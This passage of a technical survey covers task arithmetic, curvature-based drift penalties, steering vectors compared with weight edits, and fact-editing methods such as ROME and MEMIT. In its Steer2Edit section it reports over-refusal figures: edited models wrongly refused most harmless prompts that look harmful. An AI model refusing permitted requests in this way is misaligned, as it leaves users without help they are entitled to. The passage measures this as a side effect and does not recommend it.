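Tangent-space fine-tuning removes the cross terms but still lets one task vector shift the activations on another task's inputs. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty for this shift, which they call representation drift. In a linearised model, adding τ₂ at strength α shifts the last-layer activation by αJ(x)τ₂. The average squared length of this shift over the n inputs of task 1 is

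(1/n) Σ_x ‖αJ(x)τ₂‖² = α² τ₂ᵀ G₁ τ₂, where G₁ = (1/n) Σ_x J(x)ᵀJ(x)

G₁ is a Gauss-Newton matrix, a kind of curvature matrix used in optimisation. It contains all the information about task 1 needed to compute the penalty, so a hospital could share this matrix with someone training τ₂ without sharing its patients' scans. But for a model with 100 million weights, G₁ would have 10 quadrillion entries.

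Porrello and colleagues therefore use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of G₁ with a Kronecker product B ⊗ A of two much smaller matrices. For an edit ΔW to that layer's weight matrix, the penalty becomes

tr(ΔWᵀ B ΔW A)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A is the average of vvᵀ over the vectors v that enter the weight matrix on task 1. B is the average of DᵀD, where D is the derivative of the last-layer activation with respect to the weight matrix's output. The penalty is large if the edit responds to input directions that task 1 often uses and pushes the output in directions that strongly affect the last layer.

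KFAC ignores interactions between layers. It also replaces an average of products with a product of averages. If A and B are both 1 for one example and both 3 for another, the average product is 5, but KFAC uses 2 × 2 = 4.

The full loss for one task is

L = L_task + β Σ_t λ_t Σ_ℓ tr(ΔW_ℓᵀ B_t,ℓ ΔW_ℓ A_t,ℓ)

with a sum over all the other tasks t, weighted by the sizes λ_t of their datasets. The number β sets the overall strength of the penalty. To keep memory use constant as the number of tasks grows, Porrello and colleagues add up the B matrices and the weighted A matrices, which leaves one pair per layer. This further approximation lowered accuracy on ViT-B/32 only from 86.5% to 85.8%.

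On the eight image tasks with α = 1, the method, called TAK, raised the accuracy of the merged linearised model from 76.7% to 85.8% for ViT-B/32 and from 88.0% to 91.6% for ViT-L/14. An earlier method, τJp, which penalises the drift directly on the other tasks' data, reached 85.0% and 90.9%. On six language tasks with T5-base, using the best α, TAK reached 78.7%, compared with 76.9% without the penalty and 81.3% for τJp, so using the other tasks' data still helped there.

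Porrello and colleagues also measured ‖J(x)τ‖², the squared size of the first-order activation shift. For inputs from other tasks, it was close to zero with the penalty, but much less consistently so without it. This confirms that the penalty has the derived effect, but only in linearised models, where the first-order shift is exact.

Computing the matrices for all eight tasks took about four minutes, and training needed 12% more memory than ordinary tangent-space fine-tuning. The derivation isn't exact for ordinary networks, but the penalty can still help. When Porrello and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention layers of an ordinary ViT-B/32, the penalty raised merged accuracy from 78.2% to 83.1% at the best α.

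### Training an ordinary model to match a linearised one

TAK works best in linearised models, which are slow to make predictions. It also needs the matrices from all the other tasks before training starts. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DELTA, a method meant to avoid both problems. DELTA trains a linearised teacher model alongside an ordinary student model and pushes the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's.

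The teacher minimises the task loss plus a drift penalty, βτ_TᵀGτ_T. Here G is a somewhat more accurate relative of KFAC, computed once on broad reference data instead of on the other tasks. For images, the reference data are a 15% sample of the ImageNet-21k training set, and for language they are 100,000 texts from the web corpus C4. The student's loss, with h for the last hidden layer and an average over a batch of inputs x, is

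L = L_task + βτ_SᵀGτ_S + γ · average of ‖h(x; θ₀ + ατ_S) − [h(x; θ₀) + αJ(x)τ_T]‖²

Each training step draws a new α between 0.5 and 1, so the student also has to match the teacher at partial strength. The teacher's activations change in exact proportion to α.

Because the bracket contains the teacher's task vector τ_T, not the student's, the loss pushes the student's activations to grow evenly as its task vector grows but doesn't directly penalize errors in the first-order formula for the student's own weights. J(x)τ_S could still be a poor prediction if the activations change nonlinearly at strengths below 0.5, which the loss doesn't test.

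Sommariva and colleagues compared the methods on the eight image tasks with ViT-B/32 and the six language tasks with T5-base. Models fine-tuned separately for each task reached averages of 92.8% and 85.9%. The merged models reached:

| Method | Model in use | Images, α = 1 | Images, best α | Language, α = 1 | Language, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% | 78.2% |
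| Tangent-space fine-tuning | linearised | 77.4% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| τJp | linearised | 85.0% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| TAK | linearised | 86.0% | 86.1% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| DELTA | ordinary | 88.3% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

At full strength, ordinary task vectors gave worse results than the pretrained models, which scored 48.4% on images and 61.7% on language. Reducing α recovered most of the loss, which is consistent with cross terms causing much of the problem. DELTA did not need α to be tuned, even though its student is an ordinary nonlinear network.

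To find out why, Sommariva and colleagues compared the average last-layer activation of the eight fine-tuned students on each input with the activation of a model with their average weights. The difference was close to zero for DELTA and much larger for ordinary fine-tuning. This again tests averaging, not the tangent. The difference is also absolute, so it would be small if the task vectors hardly changed the activations. This was partly true, since DELTA's task vectors left the activations on other tasks' inputs almost unchanged. But matching the teacher reduced the difference more than the drift penalty did, and the penalty was the main reason those activations barely changed. So the matching probably did make the response more linear.

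Using the drift penalty without the teacher brought accuracy closer to the full method's than using the teacher without the penalty. Like the experiment on random starting weights, this suggests that limiting each edit's effect on how the model processes other tasks' inputs matters more for merging than making the edit's effects linear.

DELTA's student runs as fast as an ordinary model, but each training step on ViT-B/32 took 876 milliseconds, compared with 223 for ordinary fine-tuning, and twice as much memory. The only test on a model that generates text was small. Sommariva and colleagues trained separate task vectors for helpfulness and verbosity in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, without the drift penalty, and varied the strength of the verbosity vector. The distilled vectors traded off the two qualities about as well as tangent-space vectors did, according to a reward model. The experiment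 didn't measure hidden activations, so it doesn't show whether the two activation shifts added up.

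## Can a weight edit be replaced by a vector added to the activations?

A fixed vector can replace a weight edit exactly only if the edit shifts the activations by the same amount on every input, as a change to an output bias does. For any other edit, a single vector can at best match the average shift. Steering vectors trained for a task often come within a few points of full fine-tuning. Vectors calculated from a weight edit with the first-order formula have done less well. In the most detailed test, they produced the intended writing styles 46% of the time, compared with 80% for the edited weights.

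### The exact case

Suppose that software adds a steering vector v to the output of a classic MLP every time the model runs:

W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ + v

Adding a vector v to a layer's output has exactly the same effect as changing its output bias from b₂ to b₂ + v. The later layers receive the same activations either way, so the model's outputs are also identical. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes this equivalence for any layer of the form Wh + b and treats steering as a special case of changing the parameters. The equivalence doesn't rely on a Taylor expansion, so it holds however large v is.

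Adding v before or after the MLP's output joins the residual stream gives the same result, because the order of addition doesn't matter. But v corresponds to a bias only if the software adds it at every token position, rather than only at the last position or only to generated text. Llama's MLPs have no bias terms, so one would have to add a bias to the model first.

### When the shift depends on the input

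Editing W₂ instead of b₂ shifts the activation by ΔW₂ m(x), which varies with the input. The fixed vector with the smallest average squared error is the mean shift, ΔW₂ m̄, where m̄ is the average of m(x). Its error on a given input is ΔW₂(m(x) − m̄).

A single vector approximates a weight edit better when the edit shifts activations similarly across inputs. If an edit shifts activations by (1, 0.5) on half the inputs and by (1, −0.5) on the other half, the mean shift is (1, 0), which accounts for 80% of the shifts' average squared length. If the shifts are (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the mean accounts for about 4%. Anyone who wants to replace an edit with a vector could calculate this share first.

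A rank-one edit ΔW = u kᵀ is an intermediate case because it shifts the layer's output by u(k·x), which always lies along u but varies in strength with the input x. A fixed vector along u can therefore have the wrong strength, or even the wrong sign, for some inputs. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

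Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's activations mostly along a single direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined the vectors that LoRA adapters added to a model's hidden activations at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of vectors, the absolute value of the cosine similarity was close to 1, so the adapters mostly added multiples of the same vector. But this measure doesn't depend on length or sign, so the added vectors could still have differed in length or pointed in opposite directions at different tokens.

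In the small transformer that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained on digit tasks, the activation shifts were less uniform. The participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions over which the shifts are spread, was 1.7 at the embedding, 9.6 in the third of the four layers, 2.4 in the last layer and 11.4 after the final normalisation. One vector would therefore miss much more of the edit's effect at some layers than at others.

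### Steering before a gated MLP

Adila and colleagues use their expansion for the gated MLP to compare steering with weight edits. A small change Δx to the MLP's input produces gate and up terms of the same form as a weight edit's, with W_g Δx in place of ΔW_g x and W_u Δx in place of ΔW_u x. The weight edit's third term, ΔW_d m, has no counterpart. Steering before the MLP can change how strongly each neuron fires, but not the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. For example, if that vector is (1, 0), an edit to W_d can change it to (1, 0.1), but no change to the MLP's input can make the neuron affect the second entry.

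The first two terms are also hard to match, although Adila and colleagues describe the third as the only difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, x has 4,096 entries, while W_g and W_u each produce 14,336 numbers. Matching both terms neuron by neuron would put 28,672 conditions on 4,096 unknowns. Matching only the MLP's final output is easier, with 4,096 conditions. For a single input, there may well be a Δx that achieves this, even with the third term included, but it might have to be large and would generally differ between inputs.

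Steering after the MLP avoids this problem, since one can add any vector there. Adila and colleagues recommend steering slightly later, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. This makes no difference for a fixed vector, but it does for an adapter that calculates its vector from the activation at that point, because the residual stream also contains the layer's input and the output of attention. They found that the MLP's output was 40–70% as large as the whole layer's output in a Llama model, and concluded that steering after the MLP covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning. This doesn't follow, because they compared the sizes of the outputs rather than how much fine-tuning changes them.

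The linear adapters and weight edits are not fully interchangeable either. An adapter on the residual stream receives only the sum of the MLP's input and output. If the MLP's input and output are 1 and 2 for one example and 3 and 0 for another, both sums are 3, so the adapter adds the same amount to each. An edit to W_d would change the MLP's output only for the first example.

### Trained vectors

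Adila and colleagues tested steering after the whole layer by training a rank-8 adapter at every layer of four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each adapter compresses the activation to eight numbers, expands them back to full size and adds the result to the original activation. The adapters' average accuracy across six benchmarks differed from that of full fine-tuning by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

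They also trained two smaller versions. One adds a single fixed vector at each layer, and the other is a rank-one adapter, whose vector has a fixed direction but a strength that depends on the input. The average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Fixed vectors | Rank-one adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
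| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Letting the strength vary helped in three of the four models. Some large differences between tasks don't show up in the averages. On ListOps, which involves evaluating nested operations on lists of digits, Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points lower with the fixed vectors than with full fine-tuning.

Fixed vectors have also done well in reinforcement learning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained them on maths problems and got improvements similar to those of full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* fitted vectors to image and video generation models, using the same vectors for every prompt. On the video model Wan2.1, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the gain from reinforcement learning, compared with 69.7%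 for a LoRA of the same size.

These results show what an added vector can achieve, but they don't test the first-order formula. In all three cases, the vector was trained to work, with no requirement that it equal the average of J_ℓ(x) Δθ for a particular weight edit. The 111.9% recovery illustrates this, since a faithful copy of the edit would have recovered 100%. All the scores also measure outputs, not hidden activations.

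Adila and colleagues support their first-order analysis with one result. In Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, adapters with a nonlinearity did no better than linear ones. But these adapters are linear in the activation, while the Taylor formula is linear in the weight edit, so the result doesn't test the formula.

They did measure hidden activations in a different experiment, where they trained a LoRA and an activation adapter together in Llama-3.2-1B and compared the shifts that the two caused on 100 prompts. The shifts were strongly correlated when no constraint kept them apart. Weight edits and activation adapters therefore tend to learn similar changes when they train on the same task, but this doesn't show that one can calculate the adapter's shift from the weight edit.

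### A steering vector from one gradient step

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko derived a vector from an actual weight edit by taking one gradient step on true and false statements with Qwen2.5-0.5B and averaging the resulting activation shift over examples. They compared it with a contrastive steering vector, the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. Steering vectors are commonly made this way, without changing any weights.

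The cosine similarity between the two vectors peaked at about 0.58, at layers 19 and 20 of the model's 24, which means that about a third of the shift's squared length lies along the contrastive vector. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03. But activations tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so a fairer baseline would be the shift from a gradient step on an unrelated task.

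The cosine similarity peaked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and collapsed at 10⁻³. If the activations responded linearly, a step ten times as large would shift them ten times as far in the same direction, and the cosine would stay the same. The collapse is therefore evidence from hidden activations that the larger step was outside the linear range. But the formula can't explain why the vectors also matched less well at smaller learning rates, since the direction of the shift should settle as the step shrinks. Rounding of very small weight changes may be responsible.

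Adding the gradient-based vector to the activations of the unedited model raised accuracy by up to 10 points. Accuracy varied with the vector's strength in much the same way as it did with the contrastive vector. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko call these results preliminary because they come from one model and one task. The vector also cannot fully reproduce the original weight edit, because adding it at layer 19 leaves out whatever the gradient step changed in the layers above.

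### Steering vectors from random edits

They also ran a noisier version on 14 combinations of model and task, using OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They added random noise to the weights many times, kept the edits that most improved a task and averaged their activation shifts into a steering vector. They used one set of examples to choose the edits, the layer and the strength, a second to calculate the vector, and a third for the final scores. The control was a random vector of the same length at the same layer.

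Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko report that the steering vector beat the random control in 9 of the 14 cases. In their table it is ahead in all 14, but they may have counted only the nine where it leads by more than two points. The largest gain was 10.7 points, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on BoolQ, but the random control gained 5.7 points there, so about half of the improvement may have come from disturbing that layer in any way. The same caution applies to the earlier 10-point gain from a gradient step in the same model.

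The vectors don't seem to have worked by reproducing the weight edits. In 11 of the 14 cases, the vector improved accuracy more than the best edit did. In six of those, the best edit didn't change accuracy on the final examples, yet the vector added between 0.8 and 5.5 points. The vectors may have done better because averaging over several edits cancelled some of their noise. The choice of layer and strength may also have helped.

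Side effects were sometimes severe. In OLMo-7B, the vector for BoolQ raised accuracy on that task by 1.2 points but lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 17 points. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, steering for HellaSwag raised accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered it by 15.8 points on the worst-affected other task. The 3-billion-parameter model lost at most 0.4 points on any other task.

### First-order steering

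Kunda and colleagues turned the formula into a general method. They fine-tuned three style adapters, one each for elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. As in task arithmetic, the merged edit is ΔW(s) = Σ_k s_k ΔW_k, where ΔW_k is the weight change from adapter k and s_k is its strength. The method starts from J_s(x), the Jacobian of a hidden activation with respect to these strengths, which has one column per style.

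The columns vary with the prompt, so the method averages them over M prompts:

A = (1/M) Σ_m J_s(x_m)

This average, A, is the fixed matrix with the smallest squared error. Each column of A is a steering vector, and the vector for a mixture of styles s is As. Kunda and colleagues prove that the average squared error from using A instead of J_s(x) is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and Q is the fastest rate at which J_s changes with the input. Like the Taylor bound, this is a worst-case bound.

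Their merging method, HeRD-Merging, tries to make the edits easier to approximate. For two styles, it adds a correction that acts only when both are active:

ΔW = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + η s₁s₂R

With three styles, there is one correction for each pair and one for all three together. The method first trains the matrices R so that the merged model's next-token probabilities match a target that combines the changes each adapter makes to the log-probabilities. It then holds the matrices constant and adjusts only the numbers η, each between 0 and an upper limit. The main penalty in this stage is the ratio of second to first derivative described earlier, calculated for h_ℓ along a random direction in the space of strengths. Other penalties limit how much the first derivative varies between prompts, how far the model's predictions drift from the target and how large the corrections become.

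When both strengths are zero, the derivative of s₁s₂ with respect to either strength is zero, so the corrections do not affect J_s. Kunda and colleagues therefore apply the weight Jacobian to the whole edit ΔW(s), which keeps the approximation linear in the weights but not in the strengths. This adds a steering vector for each combination of styles, scaled by the product of their strengths.

When only one style is active, all the products are zero. HeRD-Merging then gives the same edit and the same steering vector as task arithmetic, so its second-derivative penalty can't make a single style's effect more linear. Any advantage over task arithmetic must come from combinations of styles, and could be due to lower curvature or to the additional vectors.

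Kunda and colleagues compared methods by steering one layer in each of three models, requesting every combination of the three styles and checking the outputs with trained classifiers. They measured adherence, the share of outputs that show a requested style. First-order steering averaged 46.4% with HeRD-Merging and 42.6% with plain task arithmetic. The best of the five other methods, Linear-AcT, averaged 30.3%. It adjusts each entry of the activation so that the values resemble those on text in the wanted style.

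### Why the steered models fall short of the edited ones

Using the merged weights directly gave much higher adherence, 79.9% with HeRD-Merging and 78.2% with task arithmetic. Linearisation explains at most part of the difference, because the vector also replaces each prompt's own shift with one average and acts at a single layer, while the weight edits act at all layers.

Kunda and colleagues ran a further test that removes the last of these differences by steering at every layer. With HeRD-Merging, adherence was:

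| Model | Best other steering method, one layer | First-order, one layer | First-order, all layers | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3% | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

Steering at every layer instead of only one shrinks the gap between steering and the edited weights from 27.7 points to 11.2 for Qwen, but barely changes the gap for Gemma. For Mistral, it makes the results worse, reducing the share of outputs with analogies from 16.6% to 0.3%. Averaged over the three models, all-layer steering reaches 50.3%, still about 30 points below the edited weights.

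The table also shows that the headline lead over other steering methods comes mostly from Qwen. On Gemma the lead is 0.7 points, well within the margin of error.

The remaining 30 points combine the effects of linearisation and averaging, and other causes may contribute. For example, the steering vectors are averaged over user prompts, but the styles have to appear in the model's replies, where the average shift may differ. To separate the two main causes, one could calculate J_s(x) for each prompt and add that prompt's own shift. If adherence rose to nearly 80%, averaging would be the main problem, but if it barely changed, linearisation would be the likelier cause. Comparing the predicted shifts with the true ones would be a more direct test, but these experiments measured only the style of the outputs.

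Mistral's result might be due to errors that add up across layers. Each vector is meant to be added to the unedited model's activations, but the actual activations differ more from these as more of the layers below receive vectors. Kunda and colleagues also used the squared lengths of the vectors to calculate the effective number of layers sharing the steering, which was 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. All-layer steering worked best where the steering was concentrated in the fewest layers, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

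### From a steering vector to a weight edit

Adding a steering vector to the output bias also turns it into an exact weight edit. Like the vector, this edit has the drawback of shifting the activations by the same amount for every input. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the vector to decide which parts of the model to edit and how strongly.

They begin with a contrastive vector for each layer, such as the mean activation on refusals minus the mean on ordinary helpful answers. They then make a rank-one edit to the output matrix of each attention head and to the output weights of each MLP neuron. For a component with output matrix W and a steering direction v of length 1, the edit is

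ΔW = λ v kᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

The factor v ensures that the edit changes the output only along the steering direction. The vector k determines which inputs trigger it. Sun and colleagues choose k so that, across inputs, the change correlates as closely as possible with what the component already contributes along v. Substituting k into the edit gives a simpler form:

W + ΔW = (I + c v vᵀ)W, where c = λ / ‖Wᵀv‖

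The edit multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + c and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 along the refusal direction for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one. With c = 1, these become 1.0 and 0.2. Adding a fixed vector of length 0.3 in that direction would instead give 0.8 and 0.4, shifting both requests by the same amount.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

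λ = sign(g) max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control how many components change and by how much. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component with g = 0.1 stays the same, one with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.2 gets λ = −1. The method thus amplifies components that usually push towards v and weakens those that usually push against it, so the average output moves towards v in both cases. The method needs no gradient training, but Sun and colleagues do search for good values of the settings.

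The edited models were tested for refusal of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), truthfulness and shorter reasoning. At equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, they beat the strongest steering baseline by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. The edits for safety and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons.

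The edits had side effects. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks from 49.9% to 88.2%, but accuracy on maths, programming and commonsense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0% and accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%.

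In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edits seemed to target harmful requests better than a fixed vector did. The edited model wrongly refused 66.4% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 60.1% before editing. When steering was strong enough to make the model refuse 80.1% of jailbreaks, it wrongly refused 76.0% of the harmless prompts.

One ablation tests whether the edit's dependence on the input matters by replacing k with the component's average input, which makes the edit act more like a fixed vector. Averaged over the two models in the safety test, this raised refusals from 80.7% to 82.7% but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 34.1% to 27.9%. So choosing k well seems to reduce side effects.

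The choice of components probably matters as well. AUSteer, a steering method that also selects individual units, made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse 77.2% of jailbreaks with 30.2% accuracy on other tasks. That result is closer to *Steer2Edit*'s than the one ITI, which steers selected attention heads, achieved at similar accuracy. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, each method chose its own components, so the comparison doesn't show whether changing weights is better than changing activations.

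As with other edits to output matrices, the formula is exact at each edited component. But the method calculates every g from the unedited model and then edits many layers at once, so interactions between layers can make the total shift along v differ from the sum of the planned shifts. The experiments measured behaviour, not hidden activations, so the size of that difference is unknown.

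## How do fact-editing methods find a weight change that produces a wanted activation?

The best-known fact-editing methods first use gradient descent to find a hidden activation that would make the model give the new answer, then solve a least-squares problem for the weight edit that produces this activation. For a single weight matrix, the second step involves no linear approximation. Nonlinearity becomes a problem when a method spreads the change over several layers. In a test with 2,000 facts, the standard way of spreading it left 36% of the wanted change in hidden activations unachieved, while a newer way left 3%.

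### Finding the layer, the key and the target

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which changes one fact by editing the output matrix of one MLP. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and we want it to answer "Paris".

To decide where to edit, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew and added noise to the embeddings of each subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. It then restored the original activations in selected places and measured how much the probability recovered. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs. The paper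 concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token.

The key, k, is the vector that enters the MLP's output matrix W at that token. It is unrelated to attention keys. The key varies somewhat with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 50 short random prefixes.

The target is the vector that W should output for this key. ROME finds it by gradient descent on the vector, with all weights held fixed. It replaces the MLP's output with a trial vector and adjusts that vector at each step to make "Paris" more likely. A second term in the loss keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

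This search runs the model's actual upper layers, so the target activation accounts for their nonlinearity. The search doesn't need a first-order formula to be accurate from the edited layer through to the answer.

### The least-squares problem

To edit several facts together, put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and their targets as the columns of M. A third matrix, K₀, holds keys from ordinary text, for which the outputs should stay the same. The edit ΔW minimises

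‖(W + ΔW)K − M‖² + λ‖ΔW K₀‖²

The first term measures how far the outputs for the new facts are from their targets, and the second measures how much the edit changes the other outputs. The number λ sets the balance between them. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ΔW is zero:

(WK + ΔW K − M)Kᵀ + λ ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms with ΔW and multiplying by an inverse gives

ΔW = (M − WK)Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

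*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) derives the same solution for MEMIT but writes λK₀K₀ᵀ as a single matrix C₀. The derivation assumes that pretraining has already made W the best least-squares fit to the facts it stores. This assumption is unnecessary if the edited matrix only has to reproduce the old outputs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states the problem this way and reaches the same formula.

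The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper has a misprint. It uses the equivalent of K₀Kᵀ where it should use K₀K₀ᵀ, and K₀Kᵀ is defined only if K₀ and K have the same number of columns.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so MEMIT estimates them from sample text. It averages kkᵀ over the keys k in the sample and typically multiplies the result by 15,000. Ordinary text therefore counts as much as 15,000 typical keys, whatever the size of the sample. A larger multiplier protects other outputs better but leaves the new facts further from their targets. A stricter alternative allows only edits that leave the protected outputs unchanged. The same algebra can also remove knowledge from a model if the targets are different.

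As with other edits to an MLP's output matrix, an edit of any size changes the output for a key k by exactly ΔW k, because it leaves the keys unchanged. The output can still miss the target because λ forces a compromise or because the key on a real prompt differs from the average key, but neither is a linearisation error.

### A rank-one example

For a single fact, let r be the wanted change, which is the target minus the current output Wk. If K₀K₀ᵀ is the identity matrix and λ shrinks towards zero, the formula becomes the smallest one-matrix edit derived earlier:

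ΔW = r kᵀ / ‖k‖²

For example, if the key is (1, 2) and the wanted change is (0.5, 0), the squared length of the key is 5, so the top row of ΔW is 0.5 × (1, 2) / 5 = (0.1, 0.2) and the bottom row is zero. Multiplying ΔW by the key gives the wanted 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 in the first entry. The output for the key (2, −1) doesn't change because that key is perpendicular to (1, 2), but the first entry of the output for the key (1, 1) shifts by an unintended 0.3.

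Setting λ = 1 makes the whole edit a sixth smaller. The shift at the edited key drops from 0.5 to 0.417, and the shift at (1, 1) drops from 0.3 to 0.25.

ROME has no λ, because it requires the edited key to reach its target exactly. Among the edits that satisfy this condition, it chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for ordinary text:

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

Suppose the sample of ordinary text contains the key (1, 1) four times and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. C has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the top row of the edit becomes (−0.167, 0.333). The edit still produces the wanted shift of 0.5 for the edited key, and the unwanted shift for (1, 1) falls from 0.3 to 0.167. But the key (2, −1), which isn't in the sample, now shifts by −0.667 instead of zero. ROME reduces unwanted shifts along directions that are common in the sample, but can increase them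 along rare ones.

Several similar keys are harder to handle. If the output for (1, 1) must not change at all, the only possible top row is (−0.5, 0.5), which is about three times as long as (0.1, 0.2). The more similar two keys are, the larger the edit needed to treat them differently. Gupta and colleagues had a related problem when they extended ROME's exact condition to many facts. The matrix they had to invert was often close to singular, so they added 0.1 to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable.

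### From one fact to thousands

CounterFact is the standard test set for these methods. It consists of false statements that should become more likely than the true ones after editing. When ROME edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, one fact at a time, the false answer became more likely than the true one for 99.9% of the facts and 99.1% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose facts should stay the same, the true answer was more likely 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing.

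ROME copes badly with many facts. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to the same model, its scores started to fall at 32 facts, and after 10,000 facts the false answer was more likely for only 50.2% of them. MEMIT inserted the same 10,000 facts in one batch and reached 98.9%, with 88.6% on rephrased prompts and 73.7% on similar subjects. (Ren and colleagues report that repeated editing also damages a model's other abilities.)

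Unlike ROME, MEMIT solves for all facts together, replaces the exact condition with a compromise, and spreads the edit over several layers. Gupta and colleagues separated these differences. When both methods edited a single fact in a single layer of GPT-J, their overall scores were identical. In Llama-2-7B, ROME scored higher on rephrased prompts (96.7% versus 91.7%) and MEMIT scored higher on similar subjects (82.8% versus 80.8%), as one would expect if MEMIT stops short of the target activation.

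EMMET extends ROME to solve for many facts together, while still requiring the edited weights to produce each wanted activation exactly. It performed about as well as MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 facts, so solving for the facts together seems to matter more than MEMIT's compromise between fitting new facts and preserving existing outputs.

Spreading the edit across several layers helps mainly with large batches. With only one edited layer, MEMIT could handle 256 facts in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. With larger batches, editing several layers improved the results for the two GPT models but not for Llama. These scores measure the models' outputs rather than their hidden activations.

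### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a target for the hidden activation at layer 8, again by gradient descent. Let R be the gap between that target and the current activation. MEMIT edits layer 3 so that its output changes by about R/6, then runs the model again and measures the new gap. It then edits layer 4 to change its output by about a fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 by a quarter, and so on, up to layer 8, where the edit aims to close the whole remaining gap. MEMIT measures the gap again before each edit so that later edits can make up for what earlier ones missed.

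According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT's settings for GPT-J allow large shifts, up to 0.75 times the length of the original activation. By the earlier calculation for normalisation, the linear approximation for a perpendicular shift of that size is off by about a third of the predicted shift. For a shift one-sixth as large, the error is about 6% of the predicted shift, so dividing the change among layers also makes the approximation more accurate at each step.

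The direction of the shift is a bigger problem. MEMIT edits layer 3 to produce a change along R, but R is the gap at layer 8. To first order, a change of R/6 at layer ℓ becomes J_ℓ→L R/6 at layer L. Liu and colleagues show that this still points along R only if R is an eigenvector of J_ℓ→L with a positive eigenvalue. There is no particular reason to expect this, because J_ℓ→L depends only on the layers in between, while R also depends on the layers above and below them.

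A weaker condition, that RᵀJ_ℓ→L R is positive, is enough for the change arriving at layer L to have a positive component along R. This holds for every nonzero R if the symmetric part of the Jacobian, ½(J_ℓ→L + J_ℓ→Lᵀ), is positive definite.

For example, let the layer-to-layer Jacobian have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). It turns every vector by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, so it has no real eigenvectors. But its symmetric part is the identity matrix, which is positive definite. Suppose that the gap is R = (1, 0):

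| Change requested at the earlier layer | Change that arrives | Length of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
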